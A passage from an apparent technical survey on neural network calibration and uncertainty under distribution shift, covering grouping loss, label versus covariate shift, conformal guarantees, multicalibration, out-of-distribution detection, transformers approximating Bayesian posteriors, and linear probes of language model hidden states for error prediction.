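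A learner has a reason to make this distinction, because using two separate confidences instead of a constant one lowers the source Brier score from 0.120 to 0.106. But the learner also needs enough examples. With 1,000 labelled source examples, about 100 are type B, which is enough to estimate the accuracy on B to within about 5 points. With 50 examples, only about 5 are type B. About a fifth of the time, the network would get at least four of those five right, and B would look about as easy as A. The same 28-point gap is therefore good evidence of a flaw with 1,000 examples but weak evidence with 50.

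Now suppose that type B never occurs in the source, and that the network's answers on B could be right either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner has no basis for giving B a different confidence in each. Any confidence it chooses will be wrong by at least 40 points in one of them, and even a cautious 50% is wrong by 40 points in both. Collecting unlabelled B inputs doesn't help, because they also look the same in both cases. Any learner would have this problem, so the resulting miscalibration can't be evidence that neural networks in particular are unable to represent uncertainty.

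### Hidden errors in real networks

Real networks make errors that cancel out within a confidence level. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) measured these errors using the grouping loss. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of $a(x)$ among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over confidence levels. It is the part of the refinement term that better information about the input could remove. In the example above, the grouping loss in the source is 0.0144, exactly the difference between the two Brier scores before rounding.

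Nobody knows $a(x)$ for individual photographs, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss. At each confidence level, they used half of the answers to divide the network's feature space into regions with different accuracies, then measured each region's accuracy on the other half. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and the loss remained after recalibration on these new images. ConvNeXt could be calibrated overall while being strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifiers had little or no grouping loss. A language model trained to recognise five topics showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five unseen topics but no sign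 of it on the familiar ones.

The training data may have contained the relevant groups even though the grouping loss on familiar data is low. If type B made up 0.1% of the source instead of 10%, the source grouping loss would be about 0.00016, which is far too small to detect, but the gap would still be large on a target made up mostly of type B.

Photographs also complicate the idea of overlap. Almost no photograph occurs twice, so a density ratio over exact images is of little use. Pampari and Ermon instead estimated the ratio from a layer of features that the network had learned to make similar across source and target. Using the reweighting formula then also requires assuming that answers to inputs with the same features are equally likely to be right in both distributions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a network for handwritten and printed digits had an ECE of about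 1.5% on its source collections and 16.2% on a new one. A learner could have found the error rates for the new styles of digit from the source labels only if those styles were rare in the source rather than missing from it, and calling the change covariate shift doesn't settle which was the case.

### Why unlabelled target data aren't enough

A learner can often collect unlabelled inputs from the target, but cannot tell from them which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose half the patients in a source clinic have a disease. A finding appears on 90% of the scans of diseased patients and 30% of the scans of healthy ones. A network answers "disease" with confidence 0.75 when the finding is present, and "healthy" with confidence 0.875 otherwise. Both confidences are correct in the source clinic. In a new clinic, the finding appears on 36% of scans instead of 60%. The table shows two explanations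 that fit all these data exactly.

| In the new clinic | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy when the finding is present | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy when it is absent | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |

The network is perfectly calibrated under one explanation and has an ECE of 25 points under the other. No learner could determine from these data which explanation is true, even with an unlimited number of scans.

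In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general condition for determining accuracy under distribution shift. A learner that knows the source distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves one possibility for the target label probabilities. Covariate shift with overlap is one sufficient assumption, and label shift is another. But a method that gives correct estimates under one will give wrong estimates under the other.

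The result extends to calibration. The average confidence of a calibrated network equals its accuracy, so anyone who could always calibrate a network on the target could also find its accuracy there. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* also proves the reverse, that a perfect method for predicting accuracy would make calibration possible. Choosing the right assumption can be difficult even for specialists. For example, Head2Tails is a calibration method for cases where the training classes are about equally common but a few classes dominate in use. Its developers treated this as covariate shift, but the paper argues that it is closer to label shift, since only the class frequencies change.

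Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a method that predicted target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier ones. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then predicts that target accuracy will equal the share of target examples above the same threshold. They tested it on corrupted images, new subpopulations and several natural shifts. Its success suggests that, in many common benchmarks, confidence falls in a regular way as errors increase. However, the method has to fail on some shifts. If a network gives every input a confidence of 0.86, its confidences are the same in source and target, so no method based on confidence alone could detect that its accuracy had fallen to 0.58.

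### The cost of a guarantee

A classifier can output a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence. The set should contain the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and a larger set expresses more uncertainty. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proved that without target labels or assumptions about the shift, the average set must contain at least $(1-\alpha)K$ of the $K$ classes in the worst case, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. For 1,000 classes and a 90% guarantee, that is 900 labels.

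The proof takes a target in which the labels are completely random. A set $\Gamma(x)$ then contains the correct label with probability $|\Gamma(x)|/K$, so to reach $1-\alpha$ on average it must contain at least $(1-\alpha)K$ labels on average. Even someone who knew that the labels were random would need sets that large. But the method has no access to target labels, and if nothing connects them to the source, it could receive exactly the same data when the labels are random and when they are easy to predict. To reach $1-\alpha$ in the first case, it has to output equally large sets in the second.

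Assuming covariate shift doesn't fully solve the problem. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) showed this for predictions of a real number. If neither the density ratio nor the distribution of outcomes given the input is known, a method with a guarantee for every covariate shift at a fixed sample size must output sets of infinite average length. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) reached a similar conclusion. The two-type example suggests why finite data are a problem. If type B makes up one in a million source inputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none, even though source and target technically overlap.

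These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every distribution, but not good performance on the distributions that occur in practice. Both groups developed methods whose coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows. In Yang and colleagues' method, the error depends on the product of the errors in estimating the density ratio and the distribution of outcomes, so a good estimate of either is enough. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that reweighting gives calibrated probabilities in the limit if the density ratio is known or can be estimated well, but calls the problem "hopeless" when the ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved.

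### Multicalibration

A learner can prepare for shifts that it hasn't seen by checking its calibration on many groups of source inputs. Multicalibration requires calibration on all of them at once, and the groups may overlap. In terms of confidence, with $r = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\,(r-c(X))\,h(X)\mid c(X)\,]=0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

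Each function $h$ in the collection $\mathcal{H}$ assigns a weight to each input. It can pick out a group, for example, by being 1 for the group's members and 0 for all other inputs. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the constant function 1, the test is ordinary calibration. The network that always gives a confidence of 0.86 passes that test but fails if $\mathcal{H}$ also includes the function that picks out type B.

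A multicalibrated network stays calibrated in the target under covariate shift if the density ratio $w$ is one of the functions in $\mathcal{H}$, because the reweighting formula then gives a target gap whose numerator is zero at every confidence level. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to earlier work by Kim and colleagues. A learner doesn't have to know in advance which of the shifts covered by $\mathcal{H}$ will occur.

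Practical methods achieve multicalibration only approximately, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the average target error that can remain. The bound grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the closest function the learner checked, and it also grows when the target concentrates on a small group. For example, if the remaining source error, weighted by membership of a group, is at most 0.01 and the group makes up 10% of the source, the average gap on that group alone can be as large as 0.10. The bound provides no guarantee for a group with no source examples.

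The method that Ye and Li analysed starts with any trained predictor, finds the group with the largest remaining error, corrects the predictions for that group, and repeats. This search is needed even when the predictor is accurate overall. In their simulations, a random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but larger errors on particular demographic groups. Checking more groups improved calibration but could slightly increase the overall error, because each group then contained fewer examples. Multicalibration therefore depends on an assumption about which groups matter and on having enough data from each.

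If the label probabilities themselves change, no single predictor may be accurate under every possible shift. In the clinic example, the right probability of disease given the finding is 0.75 under one explanation and 0.25 under the other, so any fixed confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in one case. Wu and colleagues extended multicalibration to such shifts by letting $h$ depend on the label as well as the input. With too many such functions, the requirement becomes impossible to meet. For instance, including the label itself as one of the functions would require the network to predict every label perfectly, even when the labels are partly random.

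### Whether a learner should notice novelty

A learner that has seen only familiar inputs cannot always be expected to notice that type B is new and lower its confidence. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning to recognise new inputs from familiar examples alone is impossible in general, even if familiar and new inputs never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its examples, and the learner needs further assumptions to tell whether an input that falls in a gap is new or a familiar kind missing from the sample.

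| Assumption about familiar and new inputs | Can a learner tell them apart? | Can one fix a sufficient sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
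| They don't overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | |
| The same, and familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

With a known minimum distance, the learner can accept any input within that distance of a training example and treat everything else as new. But someone has to choose how to measure distance, and two photographs of the same dog can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a wolf. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the separation may hold in the features of a suitably trained network, though this needs testing for each network. Assumptions are still needed if the learner only has to rank new inputs above familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that learning to rank well by AUROC also has necessary conditions.

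Even ideal reasoning does not guarantee uncertainty about new inputs. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each function it considers possible, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a learner that considers only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data show which one is right, the learner has no epistemic uncertainty left, even about inputs unlike any it has seen. A Bayesian learner can be uncertain about new inputs only if its prior includes functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

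A Gaussian process prior shows how much depends on this choice. A common version assumes that the function's values at two points $x$ and $x'$ have correlation

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the learner has observed the function exactly at one point. At a distance of 3, the fraction of its initial variance that remains is $1-k^2$, which is over 99.9% if $\ell = 1$ and about 9% if $\ell = 10$. Two learners with the same data can therefore differ greatly in how uncertain they are about the same new input, because they assume different length scales.

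D'Angelo and Henning found that the priors implied by common network designs, including those with ReLU activations, often don't produce high uncertainty away from the data. They established this for infinitely wide networks, where exact Bayesian calculations are possible, and saw consistent behaviour in finite ones. The exact Bayesian answer is therefore a standard only relative to a stated prior, which researchers can fully specify on tasks they construct themselves. D'Angelo and Henning also argue that uncertainty about new inputs can conflict with generalisation. A prior that lets a network generalise from photographs to drawings also supports confident predictions about drawings.

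Even a learner that recognised every unfamiliar input would have to choose a confidence for it. Su and colleagues' classifier was right on 60.7% of photographs of unfamiliar varieties. If it had detected all of them and given each of the 25 categories a probability of 4%, it would have been underconfident by about 57 percentage points. The right confidence depends on how far accuracy falls as inputs become less familiar, and a learner must either assume that relationship or estimate it from labelled examples of other shifts.

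## Comparing a network with the exact answer on synthetic tasks

Researchers choose the prior in a synthetic task, so they can calculate the correct probability for every input, given the training distribution. They can then compare the network's confidence with that probability as well as with the outcome.

### A coin with a known prior

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin, and the coins' chances of heads follow a Beta(10,10) distribution. This distribution centres on 0.5 and has the same effect as having already seen 10 heads and 10 tails. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is

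$$\frac{10+h}{20+h+t}$$

After five heads in a row, the ideal learner assigns heads a probability of 15/25, or 0.60. If the test coins land heads 90% of the time, that estimate is 30 percentage points too low. Since the ideal learner makes this error too, only a departure from 0.60 indicates a flaw in the network.

Departing from the exact answer can even make a network look better. A network that gave 0.75 would be only 15 points from the true rate, but it would also be 15 points from the answer its training supports, and the same tendency would make it less accurate on coins like those in training.

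There is a good reason to expect trained networks to come close to the ideal learner. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out the standard result that, with unlimited data and capacity, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the output equals the posterior predictive distribution:

$$q^*(y\mid x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid c}\bigl[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\bigr]$$

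Here $c$ is the sequence so far, $x$ is the current query, and $\theta$ is the hidden task, such as the coin's chance of heads. The formula averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the sequence. It holds for any architecture, but a particular network may not get close to $q^*$.

### Two tasks with exact answers

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues built tasks on which they could calculate $q^*$. In one, each sequence uses a new one-to-one matching (a bijection) between $V=20$ inputs and 20 outputs. The network receives matched pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. At position $k$ it has already received $k-1$ pairs, so $V-k+1$ outputs remain, all equally likely:

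$$p(y\mid c)=\frac{1}{V-k+1}\quad\text{for each unused output } y$$

The entropy of this distribution falls from 4.32 bits at the first position to 1 bit at the 19th, when two outputs remain. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible matchings, and training covers at most about ten million, so memorising the training matchings would not help with a new one. But the distribution follows a simple rule that gives used outputs zero probability and the remaining outputs equal probability.

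Agarwal and colleagues found that the entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's output differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits in absolute value. Matching entropies don't establish that the distributions match, because spreading probability evenly over ten used outputs gives the same entropy as spreading it evenly over ten unused outputs. They therefore also compared the full distributions and found a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, of less than 0.01 nats (0.014 bits).

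The second task uses hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Every sequence has its own model, with five states and five symbols, and starts with a description of that model. The network's remaining uncertainty is about the current state. The exact probabilities come from the forward recursion:

$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;\Bigl[\,\sum_{r} b_{t-1}(r)\,T_{r\to s}\Bigr]\;E_s(o_t)$$

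Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after $t$ symbols. The sum moves the previous probabilities $b_{t-1}$ forward one step using $T_{r\to s}$, the chance of moving from state $r$ to state $s$. The factor $E_s(o_t)$ reweights each state by how likely it was to emit the observed symbol $o_t$. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty and stays as it is with probability 0.9 at each step. A warning light comes on with probability 0.2 if the machine is sound and 0.8 if it is faulty. If the probability of a fault is now 0.80, it drops to 0.74 at the next step, before anyone looks at the light. If the light is on, the probability of a fault rises to 0.92.

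Memorising is infeasible here too, since there are more than $10^{40}$ possible models even with their probabilities coarsely rounded. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 20 observations and tested it on longer ones as well. They also tested a variant whose top two layers could not use attention, the operation that lets a transformer retrieve information from earlier positions.

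| Sequence length | Entropy error, full transformer (bits) | Entropy error, no attention in top two layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 (1.5 times) | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 (2.5 times) | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The forward recursion remains correct at any length, so all of this error comes from the network. The full transformer's error grew almost 400-fold but was still small compared with the maximum entropy for five states, 2.32 bits. It grew smoothly, with no jump after position 20, which suggests that the network had learned an update it could keep repeating. The variant was also nearly exact at the training length but failed badly on longer sequences. Excellent calibration on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a method that works on other data.

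### Differences between architectures

Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with three other architectures. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Mamba, a newer architecture, also has a fixed-size memory but updates it differently. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes in the whole sequence at once, without attention or a running memory. The researchers also added a recall task, in which the network receives a list of cue–target pairs and must then give the target for one cue.

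| Architecture | Matching task: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov task: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They interpret these results in terms of three operations, which are accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about a changing state, and retrieving items by content. On this account, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence. Gaps in the training data can't explain the failures, because the training and test sequences came from the same distribution. The failures are therefore more likely than any result in the image classifier comparisons to reflect representational limits.

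But a network can fail to learn something its architecture can represent. The transformer in this table had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task. The transformer in the length test was almost the same size but was optimised for the task, and its error was about 650 times smaller. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer in the table is only about eightfold, so different training settings might close it.

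The LSTM's failure at recall doesn't look like a strict memory limit either. Sixteen pairs, with 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets, contain 256 bits of information. The LSTM's memory had 128 numbers per layer, so one layer could have held the whole list by storing two bits in each number. A long enough list would overflow any fixed-size memory, but this one was short. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as what each architecture achieved under standard training, "not absolute capability limits".

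*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers of different sizes and amounts of training on a harder task. Each symbol in a sequence stands for a pair of values that change independently of each other, but the table linking symbols to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. There are about 259 million essentially different tables. After 1,024 symbols, a two-layer transformer's loss was 0.105 bits per symbol higher than the exact predictor's. Four times as much training reduced this gap only to 0.091, while an eight-layer transformer with the same larger amount of training reduced it to 0.002. This is what one would expect if the two-layer transformer was limited mainly by its size rather than by too little training.

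Even this pattern doesn't prove an architectural limit. Feder and Urbanke trained a four-layer transformer twice with different random seeds. After the longer training, its excess loss was 0.069 bits in the first run and 0.019 bits in the second. More training had hardly helped the first run, but the second run shows that the same architecture can do better.

### Belief states in the activations

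These comparisons use only the networks' outputs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the exact posterior inside the network. They trained a transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. After any sequence of symbols, the ideal learner's belief state is the probability it assigns to each hidden state. The possible belief states of this process form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

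Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the belief states, and its output reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone doesn't produce the fractal.

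They then used a process that repeatedly generates two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't change the probabilities for the second, but it does help determine the third. The ideal learner can therefore have different belief states that give the same next-bit prediction. The transformer preserved these differences. Distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

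Shai and colleagues could recover these belief states only by combining activations from all layers, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between them. The loss didn't harm next-bit prediction, which doesn't need those distinctions, but a probe of the final layer alone would have missed them. They can matter for later predictions, because the belief state determines the probabilities of future sequences of any length, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows.

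*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found this kind of geometry in LSTMs as well as transformers. This is evidence against the idea that LSTMs can't update beliefs about a changing state, though learning one fixed process is easier than reading a new set of transition probabilities in every sequence. The method also requires the exact belief states, which are unknown for large language models, so probes of those models usually predict something else, such as whether an answer is right.

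### Longer sequences and discounted evidence

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for one way that transformers depart from the exact answer on long sequences. The setting is empirical Bayes, where many hidden quantities come from a shared but unknown distribution. For example, an insurer might know how many claims each driver made last year and want to estimate every driver's underlying claim rate. The other drivers' claims help because they show how rates vary across the population.

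The transformers in this work have no position information, and each output depends only on the driver's own count and on the proportions of the different counts in the whole sequence. Such a network produces the same estimates for a sequence as for ten copies of it placed end to end, although the longer sequence should count as more evidence. Cannella and colleagues showed that a network that has learned the exact answer at length $n$ will, at a longer length $n_\text{test}$, use a fractional posterior:

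$$\Pi^{\alpha}(G\mid X)\;\propto\;\Pi(G)\,\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n_\text{test}} f_G(X_i)\Bigr)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{n_\text{test}}$$

Here $G$ is a possible shared distribution, $\Pi(G)$ is its prior probability, and $f_G(X_i)$ is the probability of the count $X_i$ under $G$. The exponent $\alpha$ scales down the weight of each observation so that together they never count as more than $n$ observations. If a network of this kind were trained on sequences of 20 tosses of the Beta(10,10) coins and then received 200 tosses with 120 heads, it would treat them as 12 heads in 20 and give heads a probability of 0.55. The exact answer is 0.59.

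Cannella and colleagues compared the outputs of trained transformers with fractional posteriors for many values of $\alpha$. The closest match was at $\alpha \approx n/n_\text{test}$ for each combination of lengths. In a separate experiment, networks trained at length 512 kept giving better estimates on longer sequences, but the improvement could level off, as the theory predicts.

This limit is representational. Training on a mixture of lengths wouldn't remove it, because the network still couldn't tell a sequence from its repetition. But not all transformers have it. Feder and Urbanke point out that a transformer with a special token at the start of each sequence can recover a count from the share of attention that token receives.

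### Changing the prior

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the kind of shift in the coin example, where the test tasks come from a different prior. They tested longer sequences and hidden Markov models with randomly relabelled states, and the relabelling hardly changed the entropy error. But their training distribution treats all state labels alike, so a relabelled model is as likely in training as the original. The result confirms that the network doesn't depend on particular labels, but it doesn't test a shift. To do that, they would have had to train a network on one prior, test it on another, and compare it with the exact posterior under the training prior.

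In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke compared a small transformer with an ideal learner. They trained the transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, then tested it on coins that land heads 40% of the time. An ideal learner with this training concludes that the test coin lands heads 20% of the time. It therefore predicts tails with confidence 0.80 but is right only 60% of the time, and seeing more tosses doesn't fix this. In the long run, its loss is 0.151 bits per toss higher than that of someone who knows the true rate.

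The transformer also had a persistent excess loss, which differed from the ideal learner's by at most 0.039 bits. Where the gap was largest, the transformer's loss was lower. Feder and Urbanke trained the same architecture on coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This network stayed within 0.009 bits of its own ideal learner, whose excess loss on the 40% coins shrinks towards zero. The overconfidence therefore came from the training data, since it went away when the same architecture was trained on different coins.

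They also tested the first network on coins that switched from 20% heads to 80% after 128 tosses. A hundred tosses after the switch, the ideal learner typically still favours the 20% coin by about ten billion to one, because it assumes that a coin never changes. It predicts tails with confidence 0.80 and is right 20% of the time. The ideal learner's excess loss at this point was about 1.1 bits, and the transformer's loss was 0.17 bits lower. The transformer may have done better without detecting the switch, because such sequences are extremely rare under the training prior and training therefore does little to make it give the exact answer for them.

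Feder and Urbanke found similar agreement on sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of independently changing values. This time the mapping from symbols to pairs stayed the same throughout training. In one test they shuffled the symbols, so that the two values given by the old mapping were no longer independent. In the others they changed the transition probabilities after 256 symbols. The table shows how much the loss after 1,024 symbols exceeded that of a predictor that knows the true process.

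| Test sequences | Ideal learner (bits) | Two-layer transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Shuffled symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| New transition probabilities for one value | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| New transition probabilities for both values | 0.417 | 0.416 |

Each shift hurt the ideal learner almost as much as it hurt the network. Someone who compared the network only with the outcomes would have seen its excess loss rise 35-fold on shuffled symbols and might have blamed the network. Earlier in those sequences, the network did do worse than the ideal learner, with a loss 0.209 bits higher after 32 symbols. For four-layer networks with the same amount of training, the gap was 0.062 bits.

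Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that a network can match the exact prediction for the next toss without matching the exact posterior. For example, Beta(15,10) and Beta(150,100) both give a 0.60 chance of heads, but the second represents much more certainty about the coin. Five more heads would raise the first probability to 0.67 and the second only to 0.61. To estimate a network's implied posterior, they had it generate many long continuations of a sequence and calculated the share of heads in each completed sequence. For a network trained on coins with a uniform prior and given 5 heads in 32 tosses, the spread of these shares closely matched the exact posterior.

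Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on a small set of tasks, such as eight urns with different mixtures of coloured balls, and tested them on new tasks from the broader distribution that the set came from. For urns, and less clearly for Markov chains, the implied posterior matched the exact posterior for the small set of training tasks. For linear regression, it matched neither that posterior nor the one for the broader distribution. They couldn't tell whether the regression network's posterior really differed from both or whether their method's assumptions had failed.

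Networks trained on more tasks made predictions closer to the posterior for the broader distribution, even though the posterior for the training tasks alone still gave the lowest training loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network approached the broader posterior early in training, then moved back towards the narrower one. A network can therefore do better on new tasks by departing from the posterior for its training tasks, but longer training can remove this benefit.

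### Uncertainty about the task and about the weights

These networks are small. Feder and Urbanke's have about 0.1 million to 26 million parameters, and most of Agarwal and colleagues' have 2 to 5 million. Feder and Urbanke expect a language model to keep predicting less well on text unlike its training data, however long the prompt, but they haven't tested this. For language models, there is also no known prior from which to calculate the exact answer.

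The kind of uncertainty matters more than the size. Each network trained on a very large number of tasks, and the exact posterior describes its uncertainty about which task it has been given. An image classifier usually learns a single task from a single training set. When it is shown an unfamiliar variety of dog, its uncertainty is over which of the many functions that fit the training photographs is right, and therefore over its weights. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their networks represent uncertainty over weights.

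In the two-point coin example, 40% heads in 1,000 tosses is about 16 standard deviations from the expected result for a 20% coin. A statistician would conclude that the assumption of only two kinds of coin was wrong. But the exact posterior gives no probability to any other kind of coin, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would remain confident that the coin lands heads 20% of the time.

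## Testing whether the hidden layers hold the missing information

Researchers have no exact posterior to look for in the hidden layers of image classifiers and language models, so they usually train probes on those layers to predict errors. Under distribution shift, one probe isn't enough, because it can fail when the information is present but encoded differently.

### The source probe and the target probe

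A typical probe is a logistic regression on the features $h$ of one layer:

$$P(\text{right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the network unchanged. The weights define a direction in feature space, and the further an input's features lie along it, the higher the probe's output. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity to predict, and label it for both source and target inputs.
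2. Train one probe on source data and confirm that it works on new source inputs.
3. Train another probe of the same kind on part of the labelled target data.
4. Test both probes on the rest of the target data.

| Source probe on target data | Target probe on target data | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The features hold the information in the same form as before |
| Fails | Works | The features hold the information in a different form |
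| Fails | Fails | The information is absent, or this kind of probe can't extract it |

If only the source probe works, the target probe probably had too few examples.

Suppose a layer has just two features. On source questions, the first feature is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is always 0. On target questions, the two features swap roles. The source probe puts all its weight on the first feature, so its AUROC on the target questions is 0.5. The target probe puts its weight on the second feature and scores 1. If the first feature were instead −1 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones on the target questions, the source probe would score 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore evidence that the layer holds the information, but an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't show whether it does.

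The target probe is trained on labels that the network never had. In the example, the second feature never varied in the source data, so no readout trained on those data could have learned to use it. A successful target probe shows that the features kept the information, but it doesn't show that the network's readout was badly designed, because the source data may not have indicated which features to use.

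### Error and novelty

A probe can predict whether the answer is wrong or whether the input is novel, but a network can still answer correctly on a novel input. Su and colleagues' classifier was right on most photographs of unfamiliar varieties, so most alarms from a perfect novelty detector would have been false for a user looking for errors.

The reverse also happens. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined ImageNet photographs to which more than one label applies. Classifiers were reasonably less certain about these photographs, but scores based on that uncertainty separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The uncertainty reflected doubt about which label to choose, and that is a poor guide to whether an image belongs to a new class.

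A language model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, and a probe that reads only the question outputs 0.6. The probe's expected Brier score is 0.24 when judged against single answers, but a perfect 0 when judged against the 60% success rate. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the two scores always differ by the variance in correctness, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

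The researchers trained linear probes to predict a model's success rate on each question, which they estimated from 100 answers. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the probe for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had a Brier score of 0.110, against 0.184 for the model's verbal confidence after recalibration (lower is better). For gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored 0.103 and the recalibrated verbal confidence scored 0.081, so that model's verbal confidence contained at least as much of the relevant information as a linear probe could extract.

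### Comparing the probe with the output

A probe can score well just by recovering the network's own confidence, so the basic check is to compare the probe with a prediction based on the output alone. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) makes this comparison on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

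| Model | Output probability | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |

Qwen3-8B was the only model in which the probe found much information that the output probability lacked. Carmichael (2026) compared 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* and found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the average probe's signal.

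A single probability is also a weak baseline, since the output includes the answer and the probabilities of all its tokens. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a stronger baseline built from the prompt, the text and form of the answer, the token scores and the agreement between repeated answers. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response.

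In another of their tasks, the models had to name entries in a catalogue of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as an error if its identifier didn't exist. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states alone predicted these errors better than errors on the multiple-choice questions, but the output also predicted these errors better. The identifier Qwen wrote alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

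*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler probe, the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions. Across 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, the probe did worse than the best output baseline in all 36 combinations. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a misconception, it beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. However, a probe given only the answers, without the questions, recovered 96% of the original probe's accuracy. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from information about whether the answer text is true, which is not necessarily a signal of the model's uncertainty.

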